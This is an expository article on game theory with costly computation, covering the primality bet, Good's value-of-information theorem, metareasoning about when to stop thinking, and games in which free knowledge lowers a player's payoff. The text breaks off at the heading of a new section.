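# Game theory with costly computation and the negative value of deliberation

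## What it means for thinking to cost something, and for thinking to do harm

Game theory with costly computation is the study of agents who must use time, memory or money to work out what to do, and who choose how much to use. Most game theorists assume that reasoning is free and instantaneous. When reasoning uses these resources, an agent can lose by thinking too long. In some situations, an agent loses by thinking even when thinking is free. Both losses are examples of the negative value of deliberation.

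*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) introduces the subject with a bet. A player receives a random odd number, n binary digits long, and can either say whether it is prime or decline to answer. A right answer pays $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining pays $1. Under standard game theory, the player should work out the answer however long the number is, because the theory ignores the cost of computation. This is sensible for a small number such as 15. For a long enough number, Halpern and Pass expect most people to take the dollar, because the cost of the computation (buying a powerful enough computer, for instance) eventually exceeds the extra $1 that a right answer would pay.

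Guessing does not help, because a player who is right with probability p expects 2p − 1,000(1 − p) dollars. That is more than the sure dollar only if p is above 1,001/1,002, or about 99.9%.

Testing whether a number is prime is easier than the example requires. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) use a similar bet in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*. They concede that fast primality tests exist and ask the reader to assume that the agent has no computer. Any other hard calculation would work as well.

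### Computing compared with receiving evidence

The player in the bet has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that one has not yet computed but that follow from what one already knows. The player needs no more facts about the world, because the digits are there to read and, together with the rules of arithmetic, they determine the answer.

Standard probability theory does not account for the cost of thinking. An agent whose probabilities obey the usual axioms is already certain of everything that follows from its beliefs, a property philosophers call logical omniscience. The statistician Leonard Savage objected to this in 1967, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes. He pointed out that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute that digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation costs more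 than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for this cost. He suspected that any attempt would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

Writers have proposed several repairs. The statistician I. J. Good suggested imagining an accomplice who knows the answer and holds part of it back, so that the agent's uncertainty concerns what the accomplice knows. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, the agent is then unsure about a person rather than a theorem. Other writers keep omniscience as the ideal and measure how far an agent's probabilities fall short of it. Halpern and colleagues let the agent assign probabilities to "impossible" states, in which a composite number is prime or a program halts sooner than it really does. An agent can then believe with probability 2/3 that a program will give the right answer, and can be wrong about mathematics the way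 real agents are.

Evidence and computation therefore rule out different things. Evidence narrows down which of several possible worlds is the actual one, as when a doctor reads a blood test that could have come out differently. A computation rules out only what was already impossible but the agent had not recognized as impossible.

The standard way to value information leaves out the computation it can save, as an example from Halpern and colleagues shows. A safe holds a secret number between 1 and 1,000, and learning the number is worth $1,000,000. The safe's combination is 40 binary digits long, and someone offers to tell the agent the first 20. Those digits don't change the agent's beliefs about the secret, which still give each number a one in a thousand chance, so a standard calculation values them at zero. Their whole value comes from reducing the combinations left to try from about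 a trillion to about a million.

Computation also differs from observation in a way that matters when other agents are involved. An observation may be available to only one person, but anyone with the same premises and a fast enough machine can run the same computation. One agent can therefore sometimes work out another's conclusion before that agent does.

### Games, equilibria and chicken

A game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A strategy is a complete plan for what a player will do given whatever the player knows. Theorists usually assess a strategy ex ante, meaning before the player learns any private information or the results of any computation.

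A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other, given the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The primality bet is a one-player game, and if computation is free, its only equilibrium is to compute the answer. A player using a mixed strategy chooses among actions at random, with fixed probabilities.

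The game of chicken illustrates these ideas. Two drivers speed toward each other, and each must either swerve or go straight. In each cell below, the first number is the row driver's payoff and the second is the column driver's.

| | Swerve | Go straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Go straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A driver does better by going straight if the other swerves (4 rather than 3), and by swerving if the other goes straight (1 rather than 0). The game therefore has two equilibria without randomness, in each of which one driver goes straight and the other swerves. Both drivers would do reasonably well if they both swerved, but neither would stick to it, because each could get 4 by going straight.

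There is also a mixed equilibrium. If the other driver swerves with probability q, swerving has an expected payoff of 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q, and going straight has an expected payoff of 4q. A driver is willing to randomise only when the two are equal, which happens at q = 1/2. So each driver swerves half the time and expects a payoff of 2, and they crash a quarter of the time.

Chicken has no natural way of settling who swerves, which makes it useful for studying commitment and prediction. A commitment is a restriction on one's later choices that others can observe and that is hard to undo. If one driver visibly locks the steering wheel before the other has acted, the other can get 1 by swerving or 0 by going straight, so the other swerves and the committed driver gets 4. A predictor is an agent that forecasts another agent's choice from that agent's program or reasoning, and acts on the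 forecast. In chicken, a predictor swerves if it expects the other driver to go straight, and goes straight if it expects the other driver to swerve.

### Net value, gross value and three sources of harm

The gross value of thinking is the change in expected payoff from a further computation, before subtracting the computation's cost. The net value is the gross value minus that cost. If the gross value is negative, thinking does harm even when it costs nothing.

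Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, gave an early formal version. Their "expected value of computation" is, in the simple case, a difference between two brackets:

net value = [expected utility of the result after more computing − utility of the result now] − [cost after more computing − cost now]

The first bracket is the gross value. Horvitz and colleagues make clear that the split works only when utility is the sum of one term for the result and another for the reasoning.

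In their running example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and an automated assistant has to recommend for or against a mechanical ventilator. Unnecessary ventilation exposes her to a long hospital stay and possibly pneumonia. If she is in respiratory failure and treatment comes late, she may go into cardiac arrest. More computing gives a better estimate of the probability of respiratory failure, but the delay reduces the benefit of treating her.

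Thinking can leave an agent worse off because computation is costly, because the agent makes mistakes in its reasoning, or because of how other agents respond. We can use the examples so far to quantify each of these effects.

Thinking can cost more than it gains. In the primality bet, thinking can add at most $1 to what the player gets by declining. If a faultless computation costs $1.50, its gross value is $1 and its net value is −50 cents. A machine that did the same computation for less than $1 would make the net value positive.

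Suppose now that the computation is free but unreliable. The player runs a quick test that is right 99% of the time, and believes it infallible. Acting on the verdict yields 0.99 × $2 − 0.01 × $1,000, an average loss of $8.02. Declining would have yielded $1, so the gross value of the test is −$9.02. This harm arises because the test is faulty and the player misjudges how faulty it is. A player who knew the error rate would see that 99% falls short of the 99.9% accuracy needed to justify the bet, and would ignore the verdict and take the dollar. For that player, the test would neither help nor harm.

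Good proved a similar theorem about evidence. If a single agent reasons correctly, free information never lowers its expected utility, as judged before the information arrives. One condition is that gathering the information must not change the thing being investigated. *The Value of Knowledge* illustrates this condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. Abbott keeps asking whether it is dry, and Costello keeps testing it and saying yes, but the tests alter the match they need.

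The spoiled match is easy to classify as a cost of the test. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes a piece of lore that every supposed exception to Good's principle likewise involves a hidden cost of learning. If that were so, cost and error would account for every case in which thinking does harm.

Chicken is a difficulty for the lore. Suppose one driver, Ann, can work out in advance what the other driver, Bob, will do. She does it for free and never errs. Bob knows that she can. Bob therefore goes straight, Ann computes that he will, and she swerves because 1 is better than 0. Without her ability the two of them might have played the mixed equilibrium, in which Ann expects 2. On that comparison the gross value of her thinking is −1. (The comparison matters. Against the equilibrium in which Ann goes straight and Bob swerves she has lost 3, and against the reverse one she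 has lost nothing.)

Ann's missing point is better treated as a separate harm, caused by how others respond, than as a hidden cost of computation. It is not a payment to anyone, and a faster computer would not reduce it. It also depends on what Bob knows. Suppose Bob has never heard of her ability and keeps randomising half and half, using a routine that Ann can reproduce step by step. She then goes straight whenever he is about to swerve and swerves whenever he is about to go straight, for an average payoff of 2.5. The same computation raises her payoff by a half when Bob does not know about it and lowers it by 1 when he does.

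These examples also suggest how to find the cause of a loss in less clear cases. If the loss disappears when computation has no cost, the cost caused it. If it disappears when the agent correctly judges the accuracy of its own reasoning, the cause was error. If it survives both changes and disappears only when the other agents' behaviour is held fixed, it comes from their responses. Real cases can have more than one of these causes.

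### Simon, Good, and the choice between capping and charging

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon objected to the "economic man" of traditional theory, who can calculate which course of action is best. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such calculations when a choice is at all complex. He proposed including limits on computing capacity among the constraints that define rational choice, and described agents who search only until they find a satisfactory option. For two middle-game chess positions, he estimated that sixteen moves, eight by each side, allow about 10^24 variations. By searching only for clearly won positions, he cut the lines worth examining to fewer than 100. In 1952, Good had distinguished Type I rationality, which follows the axioms of decision theory whatever the reasoning costs, from Type II rationality, which takes that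 cost into account. Doyle (1998), in *Bounded Rationality*, traces later artificial intelligence work on the control of reasoning to both Simon and Good.

Game theorists took up the problem in the 1980s, and Halpern and Pass identify two lines of research. Abraham Neyman began the first in 1985 by limiting computation. His players are finite automata, simple machines with a fixed number of internal states, and they cannot carry out a plan that needs more states than they have. Ariel Rubinstein began the second in 1986 by making computation costly. His players choose automata to play for them, and each player's payoff depends on both the automaton's moves and its number of states.

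In the primality bet, a player under a cap computes the answer and takes the $2 if the cap allows enough steps, and declines otherwise. A player who is charged for computation may decline even when able to finish, because finishing would cost more than a dollar. Capping also removes the gap between net and gross value, since computing within the limit is free. Thinking can therefore do harm in a capped model only through error or the responses of others.

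Like Rubinstein, Halpern and Pass assign a cost to computation, but they use general-purpose programs instead of automata and let the cost depend on the input as well as the program. They assume that players know what each program costs and that finding the best one costs nothing. They defend this for players with enough experience of the programs. Simon had argued that an agent generally does not know the costs of its own search, and his objection still holds for inexperienced players.

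## How a single agent decides whether to go on thinking

Thinking can leave an agent with no opponents worse off only if the thinking is costly or mistaken. The main support for this claim is Good's 1967 theorem about free evidence.

### Good's theorem

According to Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised in 1957. Ayer imagined someone betting on a horse named Eclipse. The bettor could estimate the horse's chances from the fact that the champion jockey is riding it, or from everything known about the race. Ayer was criticizing the view that a probability is a logical relation between a claim and some evidence. On that view both estimates are correct, so it is hard to explain why the bettor should prefer the better-informed one. Good explained that the bettor can expect to make better decisions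 with it.

The proof is short. Suppose an agent has to choose one of several acts, and can first learn for free which of the results e₁, …, eₘ is true. Write P(eₖ) for the probability of a result and EU(A | eₖ) for the expected utility of act A given that result. The two plans are then worth:

choosing now = max over A of Σₖ P(eₖ) EU(A | eₖ)

learning first = Σₖ P(eₖ) [max over A of EU(A | eₖ)]

Let A* be the act the agent would choose now. A* is still available after the agent learns the result, so the best act given that result is at least as good as A*. This holds for every result, so learning first is worth at least as much on average as choosing now. It is worth strictly more if another act would be better than A* after some result the agent considers possible.

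Others found this argument before Good. Torsell notes that Frank Ramsey sketched a similar proof in an unpublished note, Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and Savage proved the theorem independently in 1954.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Learning is free.
- Learning does not change what an act would pay in any given state of the world. Costello's match breaks this assumption. So does a case that the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, adapts from earlier work, in which someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography could first find out who the villain is. That would spoil the novel.
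- The agent will revise its probabilities correctly, by conditioning on what it learns. *The Value of Knowledge* has an example of an agent who won't: a prisoner who expects his captor to insert a "mindworm" that will make him believe the opposite of the experimental result.
- The agent will then choose the act with the highest expected utility, unlike a compulsive loser who works out the probabilities correctly and picks the worst act.
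- The agent is certain that it will do both of these things.
- The state of the world does not depend on whether the agent decides to learn. Schwarz shows that this can fail when a predictor has arranged the payoffs.

We could treat the spoiled novel as a cost of learning, which would mean the information was never free. The examples of the prisoner and the compulsive loser involve error.

Good's note was about evidence, but he treated consulting evidence one already has as a kind of observation. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Brian Skyrms extends the theorem to pure thinking, in which no evidence arrives. He replaces the assumption about conditioning with a requirement that the agent trust its future opinions. For example, if the agent supposes that it will end up 80% confident of a claim, it should consider the claim 80% likely under that supposition. An agent that expects its thinking to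 make it overconfident does not meet this requirement.

The theorem uses the agent's own probabilities throughout. It shows that an agent that trusts itself will never expect thinking to leave it worse off, provided the thinking uses no time or other resources. If that trust is misplaced, thinking can still leave the agent worse off on average.

### What a computation is worth

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this comparison into a way of choosing computations. In its simplest form, their value of computation is the expected gain in utility from choosing an act after the computation rather than now, minus the computation's cost. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that the full definition assumes the agent will choose any later computations optimally, and subtracts their cost too.

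Suppose that act A yields 10, and act B yields either 0 or 16 with equal chance. B might be a bet on whether some remote digit of π is even, which the agent could settle by computing the digit. Without computing, the agent should choose A, because B is worth only 8 on average. With a perfect computation, the agent will get 16 from B half the time and 10 from A the other half. The average is 13, which is 3 more than A yields, so the computation has a gross value of 3. If it costs 2, its net value is 1 and the agent should run it. If it costs 4, its net value is −1 and the agent should choose A without computing.

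Horvitz and colleagues call the gain from instantly completing a computation the "expected value of perfect computation". Here it is 3, so no amount of thinking about B can be worth more than that. They also show that thinking has value only if it might move the agent's probability across the threshold at which its best act changes. In this case, B is the better act only if the probability that it pays 16 is above 10/16, or 0.625. In their hospital example, the threshold for recommending the ventilator changes as the computer works.

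Now suppose that the computation is free but is right only with probability r, and that the agent always obeys its verdict. If B really pays 16, the agent gets 16 with probability r and otherwise settles for 10. If B really pays 0, it gets 10 with probability r and otherwise gets nothing. The average payoff is:

½[16r + 10(1 − r)] + ½[10r] = 8r + 5

This is less than the 10 that A pays whenever r is under 0.625.

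| Probability r that the verdict is right | Average payoff from always obeying it | Average payoff if the agent knows r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 |
| 0.8 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| 0.625 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 10 |

An agent that knows r is 0.6 will ignore the verdict. Even when the computation favours B, B is worth only 0.6 × 16 = 9.6, so the agent takes A either way and the gross value is zero. An agent that believes the same computation to be infallible expects an average of 13 and gets 9.8. Free thinking has made it 0.2 worse off. At r = 0.5, where the verdict is no better than a coin toss, it loses 1. (An agent that knows r is below 0.375 can profit by doing the opposite of what the verdict recommends.)

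If the error-prone computation also costs 2, the agent should run it only if 8r + 5 − 2 is more than 10, which requires r to be above 0.875.

### Choosing a sequence of computations

Real thinking usually takes many steps, and the best next step often depends on the result of the last one. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, model this as a metalevel decision process, which is a kind of Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that moves from state to state by taking actions, with known probabilities and rewards. In the metalevel version, a state is the list of results computed so far, and the agent can either run another computation, at a cost of c, or stop. When it stops, it receives the expected utility of whichever act then looks best.

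The value V of being in a state s satisfies an equation of the type that mathematicians call a Bellman equation:

V(s) = the larger of (i) the expected utility of the best act now, and (ii) the highest value, over the available computations, of −c + the average of V over the states that might follow

In the example where a perfect computation carries a penalty of 2, stopping at once is worth 10 and computing is worth −2 + 13 = 11, so V is 11 at the start.

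Hay and colleagues prove that an ideal agent's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c, the cost of each computation. If perfect information is worth 3 and each computation costs 0.1, the agent will run at most 30 computations on average. An agent that expected to run more would do better to act immediately.

Hay and colleagues show by example that an ideal agent can lose more utility by deliberating than the decision is worth. One act succeeds half the time. The other succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability, and the agent can simulate it to find out which. If each simulation reduces utility by a small enough amount, the best policy is to keep simulating as long as the numbers of successes and failures differ by at most one. These numbers can return to a tie any number of times. At each tie the agent faces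 the same choice as at the start, and the utility it has already lost is no reason to stop. The agent is certain to stop eventually, but no fixed number of simulations is guaranteed to be enough.

The value of a computation also depends on the agent's other options. In another example from Hay and colleagues, an agent can choose a risky act that is equally likely to pay −1.5 or 1.5, a safer act that is equally likely to pay 0.25 or 1.75, or a fallback whose payoff it knows. If the fallback is very poor, learning the risky act's payoff has a gross value of 0.25, and learning the safer act's payoff is worth nothing, because the agent would choose the safer act anyway. If the fallback pays 1, learning the risky act's payoff is still worth 0.25, but learning the safer act's payoff is now worth 0.375. An agent therefore can't rank its computations by giving each a fixed score.

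Ranking computations by how much uncertainty they remove doesn't work either. Tuisov (2026) proves in *Search as Computation Allocation* that an agent using this method can capture an arbitrarily small fraction of the available value. Suppose one computation settles an even-odds question where a correct guess earns a cent, and another reveals whether the agent will lose $100, which has a one-in-ten chance of happening. The first removes more than twice as much uncertainty (1 bit against about 0.47), but its answer is worth half a cent, while the second answer is worth $10 if the agent can use it to avoid the loss.

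Tuisov's paper, a good guide to the current state of the formalism, uses one framework for agents with a fixed budget of computation, agents penalized for each step, and agents that must prove their answer is the best before stopping. It also proves that a further observation never has negative gross value because, as in Good's proof, the agent can always ignore it. But solving the Bellman equation exactly is generally as hard as solving the original problem, so an agent that tried to allocate its thinking perfectly could easily use more time than it saved.

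### Why looking one step ahead stops too early

The usual shortcut is to judge each computation as though it were the last. If any single computation is worth running on that basis, the agent runs the best one, and otherwise it stops. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald used this one-step rule in a program for the board game Othello. The program soundly beat alpha-beta search, a standard method for such games, while examining significantly fewer positions. But Russell and Wefald also showed that the assumption behind the rule is "untenable in general".

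Acts A and B illustrate the difficulty. Suppose each test of B costs 0.1 and is right with probability 0.6, and the tests err independently. One test can't change the agent's choice, as we have seen, so it has no gross value, and an agent following the one-step rule stops immediately. Two favourable tests, however, raise the probability that B pays 16 to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69, which is past the threshold of 0.625. B is then worth about 11.1. Two favourable results come up 26% of the time, so the pair of tests has a gross value of 0.28. The average cost is 0.15 if the agent runs the second test only when the first is favourable, which leaves a net value of 0.13 that an agent following the one-step rule misses.

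Hay and colleagues prove that whenever an agent following the one-step rule would run another computation, an optimal agent would too, so the rule can lead an agent to think too little but never too much. They also prove that if the rule would have the agent stop now and in every state it could reach from here, stopping is optimal. This lets them limit the number of computations an optimal agent runs in some cases. Suppose one act has a known success rate, and the agent can simulate another whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If success adds 1 to the agent's payoff and each simulation subtracts 0.01, an optimal agent never runs more than 22 simulations.

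A better shortcut is the "blinkered" policy described by Hay and colleagues. For each act, the agent considers running any number of computations about that act, assuming it will run none about the others. It would therefore recognize that running two tests of B is worthwhile. In simulated problems with 25 acts, the blinkered policy clearly outperformed every other method they compared. The one-step rule stopped improving as the penalty for each computation fell, because it soon reached positions where no single simulation could change its choice.

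They also modified a program that plays Go so that it estimated the value of further simulations, stopped when that value was too low, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. It won up to 64% of its games against the original version on a small board. This is encouraging evidence for the approach, but the new program also chose its simulations differently, so better stopping may not explain all of the improvement.

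In other problems, a step may be useful only because it makes further steps possible. A chess program may have to examine an unpromising position before it can find the strong move that follows. Tuisov points out that one-step reasoning can assign zero value to such a step.

### The regress

Deciding how much to think also takes thought. The perfect computation in the earlier example costs 2 and has a net value of 1. If working out that net value costs the agent another 1.5, it ends up with 13 − 2 − 1.5 = 9.5 on average, which is less than it would get by taking A without thinking. To avoid this loss, it would have to know in advance whether working out the net value was worthwhile, and finding that out also has a cost.

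Schwarz, in *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, gives an argument that seems to rule out costly calculation altogether. An agent at a fork in the road can go left, go right, or calculate the expected utility of each and then take the better one. Calculating always ends in going left or going right, with the same possible outcomes as before but with the cost of calculating subtracted. The answer depends only on the agent's own probabilities and preferences, so it carries no news about what lies down either road. Therefore:

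EU(calculate) = P(left) × EU(left) + P(right) × EU(right) − cost

Here P(left) and P(right) are the probabilities that the calculation will favour each direction. A weighted average of two values is never greater than the larger one, so once its cost is subtracted, calculating is always worse than going directly in the direction with the larger value.

The same argument applies to A and B if the agent gives up 2 units of utility merely to discover that their expected utilities are 10 and 8. It then takes A and is left with 8. The argument does not apply to the earlier computation that was worth running, because the result of that computation depends on the utility B will actually yield.

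Schwarz considers two ways out. One is to say that calculating is a way of deciding, so its alternatives are other ways of deciding, such as trusting one's instincts, and not acts such as going left. Calculating might well be the best of these ways. Schwarz objects that the agent would then need a way to choose among ways of deciding, and a way to choose that, and so on. People don't go through an infinite series of choices, so the series must stop somewhere, and he asks why it couldn't have stopped one level earlier, with the agent simply going left.

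The other reply is that the problem lies in how the agent is modelled. A logically omniscient agent that knows its own probabilities and preferences already knows what the calculation will recommend, so it would waste its money by paying to calculate. The agents for whom calculation is useful are not omniscient, and Schwarz doubts that maximising expected utility is clearly the right standard for them. He thinks we need a good model of such agents before we can say when they should calculate. He regards Halpern's models, in which the agent first picks an algorithm, as a version of the first reply, and is not convinced that they solve the underlying problem. He thinks the probabilities these models assign to impossible states deserve more attention.

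In *Decision theory and the rationality of further deliberation*, Douven (2002) objects that standard Bayesian theory starts from the fiction that an agent is simply given its options. He argues that this fiction leaves out features of the situation that affect whether the final decision was rational, and that a theory can include them and still be recognizably Bayesian.

### Rules worked out in advance

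In practice, agents avoid the regress by following rules they don't have to work out on the spot. A designer can work out a rule beforehand and give it to the agent in compiled form. For a perfect computation about B, the rule is "compute if it costs less than 3", which takes a single comparison to apply. Horvitz and colleagues took this approach when they analysed offline how their inference methods progressed on typical problems, so that the system could quickly decide whether to continue.

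An agent can also learn when to stop. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe several models from resource-rational analysis, a branch of cognitive science that treats human thinking as the best use of limited mental resources. In one, people learn from experience which strategy suits which kind of problem. In another, the feeling that an answer is on the tip of one's tongue helps determine how long people keep searching memory. Researchers have trained language models on a similar principle, by rewarding reasoning that makes the right answer more likely and penalizing its length. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) treats the policies that solve metalevel decision processes as descriptions of strategies that people could use.

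Both replies fit a standard that Russell called bounded optimality, which applies to the agent's program rather than to its individual acts. A program is boundedly optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better on average in the same environment. The agent doesn't have to choose its own program, so it faces no regress. Someone or something still has to find the program, and the search may take a lot of resources, but every later use of the program benefits from it. If the search uses resources worth 1,000 and finds a rule that improves each decision by 1, as in the example with A and B, the improvements make up for the search after 1,000 decisions.

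Any such rule may work badly on problems unlike those it was designed or trained for. Tuisov makes a similar point about the formalism in general, that an agent with a wrong model of what its computations will reveal can choose the wrong ones. Suppose a designer finds that a computation about B is right 90% of the time. At a cost of 2, running it and following the result yields 10.2 on average, so the designer builds that rule into the agent. If the agent then meets harder problems, on which the same computation is right only 60% of the time, it will average 7.8 when it could have had 10. Making the computation free would reduce this loss from 2.2 to 0.2, and telling the agent the new error rate would eliminate it.

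## Why free knowledge can lower a player's payoff in a game

Free thinking can lower a player's expected payoff in a game, because the other players may change their strategies once they know what the player knows or can work out. A lone agent doesn't face this problem if it knows how reliable its reasoning is.

### A guessing game

A large number is equally likely to be prime or composite. Player 1 announces a guess, and player 2 hears it before she makes her own. If the guesses match, each player gets 2, right or wrong. If they differ, the player who is right gets 6 and the other gets nothing. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, describe a version in which the players guess the colour of a playing card, and credit it to Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*.

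If neither player can compute the answer, player 1's announcement is right half the time. Player 2 gets 2 by copying it and ½ × 6 = 3 on average by contradicting it. She therefore contradicts him, and each player's expected payoff is 3.

Now suppose that player 1 can compute the answer for free and player 2 knows this. If he announces the truth, she gets 2 by copying him and 0 by contradicting him, so she copies and each gets 2. The gross value of his ability is −1, and player 2 also loses a point.

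No other equilibrium gives them different payoffs. Let c be the probability that player 2 copies a given announcement, which may differ between "prime" and "composite". If player 1 tells the truth, he gets 2 when she copies and 6 when she contradicts, which averages 6 − 4c and is never below 2. If he lies, he gets 2 when she copies and 0 when she contradicts, which averages 2c and is never above 2. Lying is therefore as good as telling the truth only if she is certain to copy both words. If there is any chance that she will contradict one of them, he always tells the truth, and then she would do better to copy. So she copies for certain in every equilibrium, and each player gets 2. (He may lie occasionally, as long as each word is true at least two thirds of the time when he says it, but this changes nobody's payoff.)

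Finally, suppose that player 1 can compute the answer but player 2 believes that he can't. She contradicts him as before. He announces the truth and gets 6, and she gets nothing. The gross value of his ability is now +3.

Player 2 might also be able to compute. If only she can compute, she copies player 1 when his blind guess is right and contradicts him when it is wrong, so his expected payoff is 1 and hers is 4. If both can compute, he announces the truth and she copies it. The table gives the payoffs, player 1's first, when each player knows what the other can do.

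| | Player 2 cannot compute | Player 2 can compute |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cannot compute** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Player 1 can compute** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Being able to compute lowers player 1's payoff by 1 if player 2 can't compute and raises it by 1 if she can. Suppose each player can acquire this ability for free, in full view of the other, before the guessing starts. Player 2 gains 1 by acquiring it if player 1 doesn't, and loses nothing if he does. Player 1 expects her to acquire it, so he does too. They end up with 2 each, although each would have had 3 if neither could compute.

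### Why player 1 can't ignore the answer

Good's proof depends on two conditions: whatever act looked best before learning is still available afterwards, and learning does not change an act's payoff. Player 1 can still guess at random after computing the answer, but the payoff from doing so has changed. A random guess was worth 3 only because player 2 contradicted it, and now that she copies him, it is worth 2. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* makes the general point that competitors are part of a player's environment, and that the player's experiments on the rest of the environment may change how they act.

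Promising to ignore the answer doesn't help player 1 either. If player 2 believed the promise and contradicted him, he could get 6 by breaking it and only 3 by keeping it, so she has no reason to believe it.

Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, describe the same problem in the Cournot duopoly, a standard model of two firms that choose how much to produce. Suppose production is free and the price is 12 minus total output. If the firms choose at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm, the follower, sees the output of the other, the leader, before choosing its own, the leader makes 6 units and earns 18, while the follower's best reply is to make 3 and earn 9. The follower would like the leader to believe that the follower will make 4 units regardless of the leader's output. But once the leader has made 6, the follower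 would earn only 8 by making 4, instead of 9 by making 3.

### Secret, suspected and public knowledge

Player 2 may be unsure whether player 1 can compute the answer. Suppose she thinks he can with probability s, and that he tosses a coin when he can't. If he tells the truth whenever he knows it, his announcement is right with probability s + (1 − s)/2. Copying him is better for her when this is above 2/3, which happens when s is above 1/3. Player 1 then gets the lower payoff of 2, even if he can't compute the answer.

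Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argues that the usual examples of harmful information wrongly compare equilibria of two different games, one with an ignorant player and one with an informed player. Neyman puts both situations inside one larger game of incomplete information and proves that a player can't be worse off in equilibrium if only that player's information improves.

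In the guessing game, player 2 contradicts when s is 0.2, so player 1 gets 6 if he can compute and expects 3 if he can't. When s is 0.6, she copies, and he gets 2 in both cases. For a given s, being able to compute never lowers his payoff, because he could always announce what an ignorant player would, and player 2 couldn't tell the difference. His payoff falls only when s rises, which is a change in player 2's belief.

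Neyman's theorem therefore shows that the loss comes from the other players' knowledge. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, also conclude from it that a player might refuse information because others would know about it. But someone deciding whether to buy a computer while an opponent watches is choosing between two different games, so comparing their equilibria is the right way to decide. Bertschinger and colleagues point out, however, that a game may have several equilibria, so the answer depends on which ones we compare. This is why Ann's loss in chicken was 0, 1 or 3. The problem does not arise in the guessing game, because player 1's payoff is the same in every equilibrium.

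### More accurate is not always better

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved that one source of information is at least as good as a second in every single-person decision if and only if the second is a "garbling" of the first. This means that someone could imitate the second source by adding noise to the first one's signals, without any further access to the facts. For example, a test that is right 60% of the time is a garbling of one that is right 80% of the time, because anyone can imitate it by reversing a third of the better test's verdicts at random.

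This ordering does not hold in the guessing game. Suppose player 1 runs a free test that is right with probability r and then announces the result. Player 2 knows r. She contradicts him if r is below 2/3, which gives him an average payoff of 6r, and copies him if r is above 2/3.

| Accuracy r of player 1's test | Player 2's response | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Contradicts | 3 | 3 |
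| 0.6 | Contradicts | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.65 | Contradicts | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| 0.7 | Copies | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | Copies | 2 | 2 |

Player 1 benefits from a better test until it is good enough for player 2 to rely on. If player 1 had a perfect test, he would gain by visibly and permanently damaging it so that it was right slightly less than two thirds of the time.

Bertschinger and colleagues prove that in almost any game, some very small change in what players can observe gives a player less information and a higher expected payoff, unless the modeller restricts which changes are possible. But they measure the amount of information with a single number, and the change need not be a garbling. A player could therefore lose a lot of useless information and gain a little that is useful, which would also benefit a lone agent. The table above is better evidence that games differ from single-person decisions,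 because each test in it is a garbling of the more accurate ones.

### Insurance and the price of silence

Hirshleifer (1971) showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information* that public information can also do harm by destroying insurance. Suppose one farmer will harvest 100 sacks of corn in a dry year and none in a wet one, another farmer will do the reverse, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks. If they agree in advance to share, each gets 50 sacks for certain, which gives a utility of about 7.07. If someone announces the weather before they can agree, the lucky farmer has no reason to share, so each farmer's expected utility before the announcement is only ½ × 10 = 5. Having 25 sacks for certain also gives a utility of 5, so each farmer would give up as many as 25 of the 50 sacks to prevent the announcement.

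Hirshleifer concluded that a community of risk-averse traders would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had traded, after which the news would do no harm. He also noted that if people can use the news to redirect production, this benefit has to be weighed against the lost insurance. Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2003) later identified some kinds of Cournot industry in which public information has positive value and others in which it has negative value.

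Foreknowledge can be very profitable for one person without benefiting the group. In Hirshleifer's numerical example, everyone has the same tastes and the same claims to future corn. Someone who alone learns which harvest is coming can trade at the old prices and raise their expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21, or to 10.88 with some speculation. If everyone learns it, prices adjust at once, nobody gains by trading, and expected utility stays at 9.54. People may therefore spend real resources learning something that doesn't benefit the community.

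Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, consider an outsider of this kind, a "maven" who knows something relevant to a game but doesn't play in it. They study which outcomes the maven can make the game's only equilibrium by choosing what to tell the players, and use this to calculate what the maven's information is worth.

In the guessing game, a maven who knows the answer could offer to tell it only to player 2, and player 1 would know that player 2 had been told. Player 2 would pay up to 1 for the answer, because it would raise her payoff from 3 to 4. Player 1 would pay up to 2 to prevent this, because it would lower his payoff from 3 to 1, so the maven can earn more by staying silent than by selling the answer.

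### Games in which information is safe

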